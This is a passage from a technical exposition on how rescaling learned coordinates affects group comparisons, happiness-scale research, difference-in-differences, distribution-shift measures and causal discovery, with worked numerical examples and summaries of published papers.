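With more than two groups, these probabilities may not produce a ranking. Suppose three equally large groups have the values (2, 4, 9), (1, 6, 8) and (3, 5, 7). A random member of the first group exceeds a random member of the second with probability 5/9, the second exceeds the third with probability 5/9, and the third exceeds the first with probability 5/9. No monotone map can remove this cycle. The medians 4, 6 and 5 do give a ranking, but it puts the second group above the first, even though a random member of the first exceeds a random member of the second more often than not.

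### When every increasing map gives the same order

Let F_P(t) and F_Q(t) be the shares of each group at or below t. If h is increasing and both means are finite, then

E[h(Q)] − E[h(P)] = ∫ (F_P(t) − F_Q(t)) dh(t).

If we divide the scale of h into small steps, each step contributes to a group's mean its length times the share of the group above it. The difference between two groups' means is therefore the sum, over all steps, of the step's length times the difference between the two shares. An increasing map can change each step's length to any positive value.

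If Q has at least as large a share as P above every threshold, no increasing map can give P the higher mean, because each rise in the map adds at least as much to Q's mean as to P's. This condition, called *first-order stochastic dominance*, is also necessary. If P has the larger share above some threshold, an increasing map can rise steeply there and hardly anywhere else. Each group's mean then depends almost entirely on its share above that threshold, so P has the higher mean.

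In the example, the distribution functions cross at z = 1.5, which is one standard deviation above the mean in both groups. Q has the larger share above every lower threshold, and P above every higher one. Two normal distribution functions cross at

z = (μ_Q·σ_P − μ_P·σ_Q) / (σ_P − σ_Q),

which is a finite number unless the standard deviations are equal. So if two normal groups differ in spread at all, some increasing map reverses the order of their means.

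An analyst who plots both distribution functions can report where they cross. Laboratories with increasing coordinates will agree that Q is ahead at every percentile up to the 84th and that P is ahead beyond it. This is more informative than either difference in means. Dominance is harder to establish, because a few cases in the tails determine which curve is higher there, and an increasing map can put nearly all the weight on the tails.

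### The dispute over happiness scales

The fullest applied test of this point comes from research on happiness, where surveys commonly ask people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that such answers almost never show which of two groups is happier on average.

Each answer to a three-option happiness question covers a range of an underlying continuous variable, and any increasing map of that variable fits the answers equally well. Researchers often assume a scale on which happiness is normally distributed. If they set the two cut-offs between answers to 0 and 1, the shares of the three answers determine a group's mean and standard deviation.

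Bond and Lang's 2016 draft gives an example in which group B looks happier than group A at both ends:

| Answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

The fitted normal distributions have means of 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B. But B also has the larger standard deviation, 0.68 against 0.59, so the distribution functions cross at the 13th percentile and B has more extremely unhappy members. The increasing map −exp(−cx) stretches the bottom of the scale, and a large enough c gives A the higher mean. If the group with the lower mean has the larger spread, exp(cx) stretches the top to the same effect. The order of the means changes at

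c = 2·|μ₁ − μ₂| / |σ₁² − σ₂²|,

so a reversing map exists unless the variances are exactly equal. For P and Q, c is 0.8.

In their empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) apply the argument to nine well-known areas of research: national income, age, unemployment and inflation, differences between countries, a housing programme, marriage, children, the declining happiness of women, and disability. Ranking two groups without assuming a distribution would require, among other things, that nobody in the happier group gives the lowest answer and nobody in the less happy group gives the highest. No comparison met this condition. They also rejected equal variances wherever they had the data to test them.

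They then calculated how skewed happiness would have to be to reverse each finding. They compared this skew with that of income and wealth in the United States, whose means lie at the 74th and 80th percentiles.

| Finding if happiness is normal | Direction of skew that reverses it | Skew needed |
|---|---|---|
| US happiness does not rise with national income | left | less than income |
| Unemployment lowers national happiness | right | about that of income |
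| Vouchers for moving to low-poverty areas raise happiness | right | less than income |
| Married men are happier than men who never married | right | less than income |
| Married women are happier than women who never married | left | far more than wealth |
| Married people living with children are less happy | left | about that of wealth |
| American women have become less happy relative to men | left | more than wealth |
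| Disability lowers life satisfaction | right | more than wealth |

The other two areas compare more than two groups. In Denmark, happiness rises steadily with age on a right-skewed scale and falls steadily on a left-skewed one. Nigeria ranks first in happiness among 59 countries if happiness is as right-skewed as wealth, and last if it is equally left-skewed. The two rankings have a correlation of only 0.19.

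Some findings are easier to reverse than others. Bond and Lang find it plausible that disability lowers average happiness on a broad range of scales. But they considered only exponential maps, and a different kind of map might need less skew to reverse a finding.

### How extreme the reversing scales must be

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that a reversal is possible only if a variable has opposite effects in different parts of the distribution. As American incomes rose, the share of people who were "very happy" fell, but so did the share who were "not too happy". With the answers coded 1, 2 and 3, average happiness fell slightly. It would have risen if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" were more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". Even if the upper step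 were zero, the rise would not be statistically significant (p = 0.13).

Kaiser and Vendrik show that if a variable moves the share above every cut-off in the same direction, no recoding of the answers can reverse its effect. This is the dominance condition applied to answers instead of the underlying variable. Bond and Lang require more, because people who give the same answer can differ in happiness, and these differences may vary between groups. Kaiser and Vendrik consider reversals that depend only on these hidden differences highly speculative.

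Their main defence is that people probably use answer scales roughly linearly. In German panel data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the demographic variables they studied. They make a similar claim for a wide range of such variables in the 2021 version of the paper.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) tested this defence on a much larger scale. Its measure of non-linearity is the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring answers, divided by its largest possible value, so it is 0 if all gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to show with sliders how far apart they considered the answers on a scale from 0 to 10. After checks for attention and comprehension, the average non-linearity was 0.17. Most of their other methods gave averages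 between 0.12 and 0.17.

On this measure, Kaiser and Vendrik's ratio of 2.11 comes to 0.36, about twice the average. The comparison is rough because people may use a three-point scale less evenly than an eleven-point one.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced about 28,000 coefficients from 73 papers on wellbeing. Plausible scales could reverse the sign of about 25% of them, and arbitrary increasing scales could reverse about 60%. Estimates from natural experiments and precisely estimated effects were more robust. The relative sizes of coefficients were much more fragile than their signs. For example, the amount of income that offsets the effect of unemployment varied substantially even among plausible scales.

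These results support cautious use of happiness averages, but not averages of learned coordinates. People have some shared understanding of what equal steps from 0 to 10 mean, while the scale of a learned coordinate is arbitrary, so the figure for arbitrary scales is the more relevant warning. But a learned coordinate gives each case its own value, so an analyst can check dominance directly without guessing how cases with the same answer are distributed.

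### Changes over time

*Difference-in-differences* is a common way to estimate a treatment's effect from data before and after it. Suppose one hospital introduces a treatment and another doesn't. The method subtracts the change in the untreated hospital's mean from the change in the treated hospital's mean. It assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the treatment both means would have changed by the same amount.

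Suppose the treatment does nothing, and the factor rises by 0.5 in every patient for unrelated reasons. The factor is normal with standard deviation 1 in both hospitals. Its mean rises from 0 to 0.5 in the untreated hospital and from 1 to 1.5 in the treated one, so the estimated effect is 0. On the scale exp(z), the untreated mean rises from 1.65 to 2.72 and the treated mean from 4.48 to 7.39. The estimated effect is then 2.91 − 1.07 = 1.84, because exp(z) grows faster at higher values of z and the treated hospital's patients start higher on average.

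Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, prove exactly when this cannot happen. Let F₁₀ and F₁₁ be the treated group's distribution functions before and after, as they would be without treatment, and let F₀₀ and F₀₁ be those of the untreated group. Parallel trends hold under every monotone map if and only if

F₁₁(y) − F₁₀(y) = F₀₁(y) − F₀₀(y) for every y.

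If this equation holds, integrating any monotone map against both sides gives equal changes in the two groups' means. For the converse, Roth and Sant'Anna compare the map y with another increasing map that lowers all values up to some threshold by 1. If trends are parallel on both scales, subtracting one equation from the other shows that the share below the threshold must change equally in both groups. Because the threshold was arbitrary, this holds at every threshold.

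The equation holds if both groups have the same distribution in each period, as with random assignment, or if neither distribution would change over time without treatment. It can also hold for a mixture of these two cases. In their example, half of the workers in each group are young, with earnings that change over time but do not differ between groups. The other half are older, with earnings that differ between groups but do not change over time. Without treatment, mean earnings rise by 10.47 and mean log earnings by 0.50 in both groups. If the outcomes are normal, as in our hospitals, only the first two cases are possible. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) concludes that the conditions probably fail in most settings where researchers use the method.

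Data can sometimes show that parallel trends don't hold on every scale. If they did, they would imply a distribution for the treated group without treatment, and no value in that distribution could have a negative share of cases. Roth and Sant'Anna applied this test to American states that raised their minimum wage. With data from 2007 and 2015, the implied share of workers earning about $5 to $7 an hour was negative, and they rejected the hypothesis that parallel trends hold on every scale (p < 0.001). With data from 2010 and 2015 they could not reject it (p = 0.29), but this doesn't prove that the choice of scale has no effect on the result. Parallel trends before the treatment don't prove it either, since they can hold on several scales that later give different answers.

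Athey and Imbens (2002), in *Identification and Inference in Nonlinear Difference-In-Differences Models*, propose a method whose assumptions don't depend on the scale, called *changes-in-changes*. It takes a treated-hospital patient's value y before the treatment, finds its quantile among the untreated hospital's earlier patients, and looks up the value at that quantile among the untreated hospital's later patients:

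k(y) = F₀₁⁻¹(F₀₀(y)).

Doing this for all of the treated hospital's earlier patients gives the distribution expected there without treatment. In the example, k adds 0.5 on the original scale and multiplies by exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65 on the exponential scale. The predicted mean on the exponential scale is 4.48 × 1.65 ≈ 7.39, which matches the actual mean. Both laboratories correctly conclude that the treatment had no effect.

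The method assumes that, without treatment, the coordinate is an increasing function of some hidden characteristic. This function may change over time but must be the same in both hospitals. The distribution of the characteristic may differ between hospitals but must stay the same over time within each. Applying an increasing map to the coordinate gives another increasing function of the same characteristic, so if the assumptions hold on one such scale, they hold on all of them.

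If the treatment has an effect, its average size depends on the scale, and so does its sign if the actual and predicted distribution functions cross. Both laboratories can still report where the actual median falls in the predicted distribution, for example at its 40th percentile.

Changes-in-changes can't predict outcomes for treated patients whose earlier values lie outside the untreated hospital's range. Its assumptions also fail if the mix of patients changes from year to year. Athey and Imbens describe a version for that situation, which swaps the roles of group and time and generally gives a different answer. The analyst can't tell from continuous data which version is right, and so has to choose based on knowledge of the hospitals.

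### Measures of distribution shift

Sometimes we only need to know how much two environments differ, for example to decide whether a model trained in one hospital is safe to use in another. Let p and q be the densities of a coordinate in the first and second environments. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is the average of ln(p/q) over cases from the first environment. Like the density ratio used to find anomalies, p/q has the same value for each case on every smooth invertible scale, so the divergence is also the same on every such scale.

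In the example of groups P and Q, a case at z = 3 is about 2.05 times as typical of P as of Q. The ratio is the same on the exponential scale, where that case has the value exp(3) ≈ 20.1. Analysts need to compare the ratios for the same case, because a value of 3 on the exponential scale belongs to a different case, with z ≈ 1.10.

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the shares of the two populations that fall in any one set of values. An invertible map relabels the values in each set but keeps the same cases in it, so the distance can't change.

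The *Wasserstein distance* depends on the coordinate's scale. It is the smallest average distance that cases would have to move along the coordinate to turn one distribution into the other. For a single coordinate, this is the average gap between equal quantiles. Suppose a factor is normally distributed in three hospitals with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 in a reference hospital, −1.5 in a northern one and 1 in a southern one. The table compares the northern and southern hospitals with the reference hospital.

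| Measure | North, scale z | South, scale z | North, scale exp(z) | South, scale exp(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in mean | −1.5 | 1 | −1.28 | 2.83 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1.5 | 1 | 1.28 | 2.83 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence (nats) | 1.13 | 0.50 | 1.13 | 0.50 |
| Total variation distance | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

By Wasserstein distance, the northern hospital is further from the reference on the first scale, but the southern hospital is further on the second. By the other two measures, the northern hospital is always further away. Its total variation distance of 0.55 means that, given equal numbers of patients from the northern and reference hospitals, the best possible method of guessing a patient's hospital from this coordinate would be right 77% of the time.

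The two invariant measures don't show the direction of a change. A hospital with a mean of −1 would give the same values of both measures as the southern one. An analyst can also report the probability that a random patient from one hospital has a higher coordinate value than a random patient from the other. This probability shows the direction of the change once the direction of the coordinate is known.

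A Wasserstein distance becomes interpretable if the analyst first replaces each value with its quantile in a fixed reference sample. With the reference hospital as the sample, the distances are 0.36 for the northern hospital and 0.26 for the southern one on any monotone scale. They measure average movement through the reference hospital's ranking, not amounts of the factor.

### One encoder for all groups

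All these comparisons require the unknown map to be the same in every group. If a researcher fits a separate model to each group, the coordinates are h_P(z) in one and h_Q(z) in the other, where h_P and h_Q are unrelated. One map may be increasing and the other decreasing. Even an increasing map can turn any continuous distribution into any other, so separate fits are compatible with any difference between the groups, or none. The researcher then cannot use medians, the probability that one group exceeds the other, or Kullback–Leibler divergences to compare the groups, just as they cannot use means.

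If each model assumes a standard normal factor, P and Q will both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the difference disappears by construction. Bond and Lang's 2014 version gives a similar example with survey answers. In group A, 20% are very happy and 25% pretty happy, while in group B the shares are 15% and 30%. If a researcher fits each group separately with software that sets the mean to 0, the groups cannot differ in estimated average happiness. Instead, the estimated cutoff for answering "very happy" differs, at 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in A and 1.04 in B. Standardising a shared coordinate within each group also removes the difference.

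If each group already has its own model, an analyst can apply one of the two encoders to the data from both groups. This works only if the groups share a mixing function and the chosen encoder is accurate for the other group's cases, which may lie outside its training range.

Even a shared encoder does not make groups comparable if their data arise in different ways. If two hospitals use scanners with different contrast, the same factor value produces different images, and one encoder may assign them different coordinates. Happiness surveys have the same problem when groups use different standards for the same answer. Bond and Lang tested for this in every case with at least four possible answers, assuming that happiness is normally distributed on some scale, and each time rejected the hypothesis that the groups shared standards. Disabled people, for example, seemed to have lower standards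 for reporting high satisfaction, which would make disability look less harmful than it is.

Because theorems that combine environments assume a shared mixing function, the fitted coordinate alone cannot confirm that the function is shared. Two hospitals can test this assumption by scanning a few patients on both hospitals' scanners within a short time. If the shared encoder gives the same patient clearly different values on the two scanners, a difference between the hospitals' distributions may come from the equipment.

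## Reading causal structure and causal effects

To predict what would happen if someone changed one of the factors, we need to know which factors cause which. A dependence between two coordinates, or a difference between two hospitals, is not enough. Elementwise maps preserve the independence relations that reveal much of this structure, but they change the size of most effects that researchers usually report.

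Let V₁, …, Vₙ be the true factors, some of which may cause others, and let Zᵢ = hᵢ(Vᵢ) be the learned coordinate for Vᵢ. An arrow V₁ → V₂ means that V₁ directly causes V₂.

### Conditional independence

V₁ and V₂ are *conditionally independent* given V₃ if they are independent among cases that share the same value of V₃. For example, shoe size and reading ability rise together among schoolchildren, but may be unrelated among children of the same age.

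Suppose V₁ and V₂ are conditionally independent given V₃. For any sets of values A and B,

P(Z₁ ∈ A, Z₂ ∈ B | Z₃ = h₃(v))
= P(V₁ ∈ h₁⁻¹(A), V₂ ∈ h₂⁻¹(B) | V₃ = v)
= P(V₁ ∈ h₁⁻¹(A) | V₃ = v) · P(V₂ ∈ h₂⁻¹(B) | V₃ = v)
= P(Z₁ ∈ A | Z₃ = h₃(v)) · P(Z₂ ∈ B | Z₃ = h₃(v)).

The first and last steps only rename events, because Z₃ = h₃(v) selects the same cases as V₃ = v. The middle step uses the conditional independence of the factors. The inverse of an elementwise map is also elementwise, so the argument works in both directions, and the coordinates and the factors have the same conditional independences. The proof covers any invertible maps, including order-reversing and discontinuous ones, and any number of conditioning factors.

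The coordinate we condition on must keep all the information in the true variable. Suppose V₁ and V₂ each equal V₃ plus independent noise, and a weaker theorem guarantees only that we can recover V₃². Among cases with V₃² = 4, V₃ is either 2 or −2, so V₁ and V₂ tend to be high together or low together. They look directly related even though V₃ explains their whole relationship.

When a coordinate mixes several factors, its conditional independences may also differ from those of the factors. In one example with five factors, *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions* (2024) recovers only two up to a component-wise map. The other three may still be mixed with certain neighbours in the *Markov network*, a graph that links two factors if they are dependent given all the others.

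### From independence to a graph

In the chain V₁ → V₂ → V₃ and the fork V₁ ← V₂ → V₃, V₁ and V₃ are dependent but become independent given V₂. In the *collider* V₁ → V₂ ← V₃, they are independent but become dependent given V₂. For example, if two unrelated diseases cause the same symptom, then among patients with the symptom, those without one disease are more likely to have the other.

Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are *Markov equivalent*. This happens exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders among triples whose outer two variables have no link (Harris and Drton, 2012, *PC algorithm for Gaussian copula graphical models*). Without further assumptions about the mechanisms, observational data can determine the graph only up to Markov equivalence, even if the factors are observed. Determining it even that far requires *faithfulness*,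 the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Faithfulness fails if, for example, V₁ raises V₃ directly but lowers it by exactly the same amount through V₂.

The *PC algorithm*, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, first links each pair of variables unless the two are independent given some set of the others. It then orients as many links as it can. It uses only yes-or-no answers about conditional independence, so all laboratories with correct answers get the same partly directed graph. For Laboratories A and B, whose two factors are correlated, the graph is a single undirected link.

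Interventions can reveal the causal direction. If V₁ → V₂, a perfect intervention on V₂ removes the arrow and makes the two coordinates independent, while a perfect intervention on V₁ leaves them dependent. Both laboratories will see the same pattern.

von Kügelgen and colleagues use conditional independence in a similar way to prove that enough perfect interventions determine the whole graph, up to relabelling. Suppose V₁ → V₂, but a rival fit has no arrow from Z₁ to Z₂. In the environment with a perfect intervention on V₁, no other factor causes V₁. According to the rival graph, Z₁ can then be related to Z₂ only through the direct causes of Z₂, so the two are independent given those causes. The same must hold for the true factors. But V₁ directly causes V₂, so faithfulness rules this out, and the rival graph must be wrong.

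Imperfect interventions may not be enough. If every intervention changes only the noise in a mechanism, a rival model can have the independent noise variables as its factors, with no arrows between them. For example, if V₂ = 0.8·V₁ + 0.6·N, its factors could be V₁ and N. These aren't an elementwise map of V₁ and V₂, so the proof above doesn't apply.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also tested whether they could recover the graph from a finite dataset. They simulated 50 systems in which V₁ → V₂, and fitted models with and without the arrow and with the intervention targets correct or swapped. In most systems, the correct model had the highest likelihood on new data. In a harder experiment with three factors and nonlinear mechanisms, the correct model usually still had the highest likelihood, but less clearly.

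### Finding the cause among observed variables

Learned coordinates can also help find the causal direction between two variables that we observe directly. Xi and Bloem-Reddy use this as an example of a task that survives an elementwise map. Suppose X₁ causes X₂, and each also depends on its own independent noise:

X₁ = g₁(N₁), X₂ = g₂(X₁, N₂).

If nonlinear ICA recovers N₁ and N₂ up to an elementwise map, the analyst can test whether each observed variable is independent of each recovered coordinate. When X₁ causes X₂, X₁ is independent of the coordinate for N₂, and the other three pairs are dependent. The observed variable in the independent pair is therefore the cause. The result doesn't depend on the coordinates' scale, direction or numbering.

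The test needs an ICA model that recovers the noise, which requires several environments or some other source of identification. Without that, the model could be Darmois's construction, which keeps X₁ as the first coordinate and makes the second independent of it. The test would then always return X₁ as the cause, or X₂ if the construction started from X₂.

### Testing conditional independence in practice

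The proof concerns the population, and tests on a finite sample can still depend on the scale. Yao and colleagues cite a result by Shah and Peters that for a continuous conditioning variable, no valid test can detect every kind of conditional dependence. Practical tests therefore check some consequence of conditional independence. For example, the *projected covariance measure* tests whether

E[Y | X, S] = E[Y | S].

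If Y and X are independent given S, this equation holds on every scale, but it can also hold when they are dependent. Suppose Y = X·N, where N is standard normal noise and S is irrelevant. The mean of Y is 0 for every value of X, so the test can't detect the dependence. The mean of exp(Y) is exp(X²/2), which varies with X, so a laboratory using that scale can detect the dependence. If the laboratories' maps are all increasing, replacing each coordinate with its ranks makes their results agree, but the test may still miss some dependences.

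### Partial correlation and its rank-based version

For normal data, the PC algorithm usually tests conditional independence with the *partial correlation*, the correlation of two variables after removing the part that is linear in a third:

ρ₁₃|₂ = (ρ₁₃ − ρ₁₂·ρ₂₃) / √((1 − ρ₁₂²)(1 − ρ₂₃²)).

Suppose V₁ → V₂ → V₃, where all three variables are standard normal and neighbours have a correlation of 0.8. V₁ and V₃ then have a correlation of 0.64 and a partial correlation of 0 given V₂, so the algorithm correctly removes the link between them. If a laboratory reports exp(2V₂) instead of V₂, the correlation with each neighbour falls to 0.22. The partial correlation of V₁ and V₃ is then 0.62, because adjusting linearly for exp(2V₂) removes very little of the correlation that V₂ explains, and the algorithm wrongly keeps the link.

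Ranks solve this problem if the factors have a Gaussian copula. Liu, Lafferty and Wasserman (2009), in *The Nonparanormal*, call variables *nonparanormal* if some function of each one makes them jointly normal. They replace each variable with its normal scores and invert the covariance matrix of the scores. An entry of this inverse is zero exactly when the two corresponding variables are independent given all the others. With many variables, estimates of the most extreme quantiles are too noisy, so Liu and colleagues cut them off at a limit that depends on the sample size.

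Harris and Drton adapt the PC algorithm in a similar way. Their *Rank PC* reverses the arcsine formulas in "Measuring dependence between coordinates" to convert each pair's Spearman or Kendall coefficient into the correlation of the underlying normal variables, then puts these correlations into the partial correlation formula. In the chain, the Spearman coefficients are 0.79 for neighbours and 0.62 for V₁ and V₃, on any increasing scale. They convert to 0.80 and 0.64, so the partial correlation is 0 again. Without the conversion, it would be about 0.01, which the algorithm could mistake for a link if the sample were very large.

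Reversing a coordinate can change the sign of a partial correlation but not whether it is zero, so Rank PC finds the same graph.

In simulations by Harris and Drton, Rank PC did as well as ordinary PC on normal data and considerably better on other nonparanormal data, with hardly any extra computing time. *High-dimensional consistency in score-based and hybrid structure learning* (2015) uses the same kind of rank-based partial correlations in methods that search for the graph with the best score.

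Laboratories with monotone coordinates will agree on whether the copula is Gaussian, but theorems that allow any mechanism don't guarantee a Gaussian copula. If V₂ is V₁² plus noise and V₁ is symmetric around 0, the rank correlation is zero and Rank PC misses the link. An analyst can check for such cases by converting the coordinates to normal scores and plotting each pair. A curved pattern, as in this example, means Rank PC is unsuitable.

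### Methods that assume a form for the mechanism

Some methods can orient a link without interventions by assuming the mechanism has a simple form. In an *additive-noise model*, an effect equals some function of its causes plus independent noise. A method based on this model fits it in both directions and chooses the direction in which the noise is independent of the supposed cause.

A monotone map can change the answer. Suppose V₁ and V₂ are standard normal with correlation 0.8, and two more laboratories, C and D, each stretch only one coordinate.

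| Laboratory | Coordinates | Does "first causes second" fit? | Does "second causes first" fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | V₁, V₂ | yes | yes |
| B | exp(2V₁), −exp(2V₂) | no | no |
| C | exp(2V₁), V₂ | yes | no |
| D | V₁, exp(2V₂) | no | yes |

For Laboratory C, the second coordinate equals 0.4 times the logarithm of the first, plus independent noise, so the model fits with the first coordinate as the cause. It does not fit in the other direction, because the noise multiplies the result instead of adding to it, so the spread of the first coordinate grows with the second. The reverse is true for Laboratory D. C and D would therefore report opposite causes for the same data only because they use different scales.

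Additive noise can be more useful as an assumption about the true factors when fitting the model. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) proves that if an effect and a smooth invertible map of it both have additive noise, the map must be affine. The assumption narrows the possible maps for every factor that has a cause. The direction of the arrow matters, though, because D's data fit an additive-noise model with the arrow reversed, even though D's second coordinate is not an affine map of V₂.

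The widely used LiNGAM method makes the stronger assumption that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus non-Gaussian noise. Affine maps preserve this form, but other monotone maps generally do not.

A correct graph from LiNGAM is also weak evidence that the coordinates are correct. Yao and colleagues simulated 100 linear systems in which the first of three coordinates was a mixture of two factors, and LiNGAM still found the correct graph in 77% of them.

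Some other methods order variables by their variance, since effects can accumulate noise from their causes. These methods are unsuitable even for coordinates known only up to rescaling, because multiplying a coordinate by 10 can move it from the beginning of the order to the end.

The *post-nonlinear model* adds a final invertible distortion to the additive-noise model. As *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) writes it, each variable is

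Vⱼ = gⱼ(fⱼ(causes of Vⱼ) + Nⱼ),

where gⱼ is invertible. Applying hⱼ to Vⱼ replaces gⱼ with hⱼ∘gⱼ, which is also invertible. Changing the scale of the causes only changes fⱼ. The coordinates therefore follow a post-nonlinear model with the same graph and the same noise. *Towards Identifiable Latent Additive Noise Models* (2024) relies on this kind of composition when it extends its results from additive noise to post-nonlinear models, where it recovers the factors up to a component-wise invertible map.

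The post-nonlinear model fits in both directions for all four laboratories, because converting their coordinates to normal scores recovers a jointly normal pair. All four conclude that the direction is undetermined, which is correct for jointly normal factors without interventions. According to *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, the disadvantage of post-nonlinear models is that they are harder to fit than additive-noise models.

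The table shows which methods are suitable for each class of unknown map, assuming that the true factors meet the method's own conditions.

| Method | Rescaling | Affine | Monotone | Any invertible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional independence, in the population | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Post-nonlinear model | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rank PC | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Partial correlation | yes | yes | no | no |
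| Additive-noise model | yes | yes | no | no |
| LiNGAM | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ordering by variance | no | no | no | no |

### The strength of a causal arrow

Once the graph is known, the next question is how strongly one factor affects another. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, compare an arrow to a wire. To measure V₁ → V₂, they imagine cutting the wire and feeding the loose end with random values from V₁'s own distribution, independent of everything else. The *causal influence* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original joint distribution and the one after the cut. If W stands for the other direct causes of V₂, this is

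C(V₁ → V₂) = E[ln( p(V₂ | V₁, W) / p_cut(V₂ | W) )],

where p_cut(v₂ | w) = ∫ p(v₂ | v, w)·p₁(v) dv and p₁ is the density of V₁.

In their example, older people request a vaccine more often, but it works less well for them. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection means giving the same number of doses to people at random. The causal influence measures how much this changes the relationship between age, the choice to be vaccinated, and infection.

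Simpler measures can miss an influence. Suppose separate fair coin flips set two switches, and a light is on exactly when the switches differ. Changing one switch always changes the light, but its average effect is zero because the light is on half the time either way. The switch's causal influence on the light is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Conditional mutual information gives the same value here, but it can understate the influence when one cause is nearly a copy of another. If W almost determines V₁, then V₁ adds little information once we know W, even if it strongly affects V₂. The cut avoids this by letting V₁ vary independently of W.

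Causal influence has the same value for every solution in the equivalence class (von Kügelgen et al., Theorem 4.2). The cut changes only the mechanism of V₂, so the other mechanisms cancel in the ratio, leaving p(v₂ | v₁, w) / p_cut(v₂ | w). If we replace V₂ with Z₂, the change-of-variables formula multiplies both densities by |dv₂/dz₂|, which also cancels. Replacing V₁ with Z₁ doesn't change the integral in p_cut, because substitution turns q₁(z₁) dz₁ into p₁(v₁) dv₁, where q₁ is the density of Z₁. Changing the scale of W only relabels the values being conditioned on. Each case's ratio is therefore unchanged, and so is the average of the log ratio.

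Now suppose that in the two laboratories' example, the first factor causes the second:

V₂ = 0.8·V₁ + 0.6·N,

where N is standard normal and independent of V₁. V₂ has no other causes, so the distribution after the cut is p(v₁)·p(v₂), and the causal influence equals the mutual information, which is 0.51 nats in both laboratories.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest comparing causal influences between datasets to detect changes in mechanisms. But the influence also depends on how much V₁ varies. In a hospital where V₁ has a standard deviation of 0.5, the same equation gives an influence of only 0.18 nats. An analyst should therefore check whether the distribution of V₁ has changed before concluding that the mechanism has.

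Causal influence doesn't show whether V₁ raises or lowers V₂, and the influence of several arrows together is not simply the sum of their individual influences. Janzing and colleagues note that removing several arrows together can change the distribution even if each has zero strength. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) also warns against interpreting an arrow's strength as the cause's contribution to the effect.

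To estimate the influence, Janzing and colleagues fit V₂ as a function of its causes and noise, shuffle the values of V₁ between cases, recompute V₂, and compare the two samples. Comparing them requires estimating the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and in a finite sample the estimate can depend on the scale, as estimates of mutual information do.

### Effects stated in quantiles

The usual way to report an effect is the average change in the outcome when the cause rises by one unit. For Laboratory A, raising V₁ by 1 raises V₂ by 0.8 on average. For Laboratory B, the average of the second coordinate after setting the first to b is

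−exp(0.72)·b^0.8 ≈ −2.05·b^0.8.

Raising b from 1 to 2 lowers this average by 1.52, and raising it from 10 to 11 lowers it by 1.03. B's effect differs from A's in size and sign, and it also depends on the starting point. Yao and colleagues show that even for linear maps, multiplying the cause by α₁ and the effect by α₂ changes an average effect of a to (α₂/α₁)·a, which can be any nonzero number if a is not zero.

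Quantiles give an answer that doesn't depend on the scale. If we set V₁ to its 90th percentile, 1.28, then V₂ is normal with mean 1.03 and standard deviation 0.6. The probability that V₂ is above its usual median of 0 is

Φ(1.03 / 0.6) ≈ 0.96.

Laboratory B sets its first coordinate to its own 90th percentile, about 13.0, and finds that the second coordinate is below its usual median of −1 with probability 0.96. The two results agree once B knows that exactly one of its coordinates is reversed. The laboratories can also report how far the distribution of V₂ moves. Setting V₁ to its 90th percentile instead of its 50th moves the median of V₂ from the 50th percentile of its usual distribution to the 85th.

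The reference population for these percentiles must be the one before the intervention.

The result also depends on the direction of the arrow. If V₂ caused V₁ instead, the two factors could have the same joint distribution and the same causal influence of 0.51 nats, but setting V₁ would have no effect on V₂, and the probability would be 0.50. If a third factor caused both, the probability among cases observed at the 90th percentile of V₁ would generally differ from the probability after setting V₁ to that percentile.

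The sign of an average effect can also depend on the scale, for the same reason that the sign of a difference in group means can. Here, only reversing a scale can change the sign, because raising V₁ shifts the whole distribution of V₂ upwards without changing its spread.

### When the treatment or outcome is a learned coordinate

Yao and colleagues call a measurement *causally valid* for a quantity if using the measured variables in place of the true ones leaves the quantity unchanged. A coordinate can therefore be valid for one causal quantity but not another. They conclude that a coordinate known only up to an invertible map is not valid for average treatment effects if it represents the treatment or the outcome.

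Some effects can still be read in these cases. If only the treatment T is a learned coordinate and the outcome Y is blood pressure, then

E[Y | do(Z = h(t))] = E[Y | do(T = t)],

where do(T = t) means setting T to t by intervention. Both laboratories can report the average blood pressure, in millimetres of mercury, after moving patients to the 90th percentile of the factor. They can't report the average change per unit of the factor.

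If the treatment is a known drug and only the outcome is a learned coordinate, a randomised trial gives two groups that can be compared using the methods in "Comparing groups and environments on a coordinate".

An outcome with two values is easier to handle because there are no distances to distort. Yao and colleagues use video recordings from a randomised experiment on whether exposure to a chemical changes how often ants groom each other. The only ambiguity is which value means "grooming", and human labels for some of the recordings settle it. The effect is then a difference between two probabilities. A classifier's errors can still depend on the treatment, which is one of the problems their T-MEX score is designed to detect (see "Checking a learned coordinate against the truth or a second model").

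### When the confounder is a learned coordinate

A *confounder* affects both the treatment and the outcome. For example, doctors may give a drug T mainly to severe cases, and severity W also raises blood pressure Y. If W is the only confounder, we can compare patients of equal severity and then average over the whole population:

E[Y | do(T = t)] = E[m(W)], where m(w) = E[Y | T = t, W = w].

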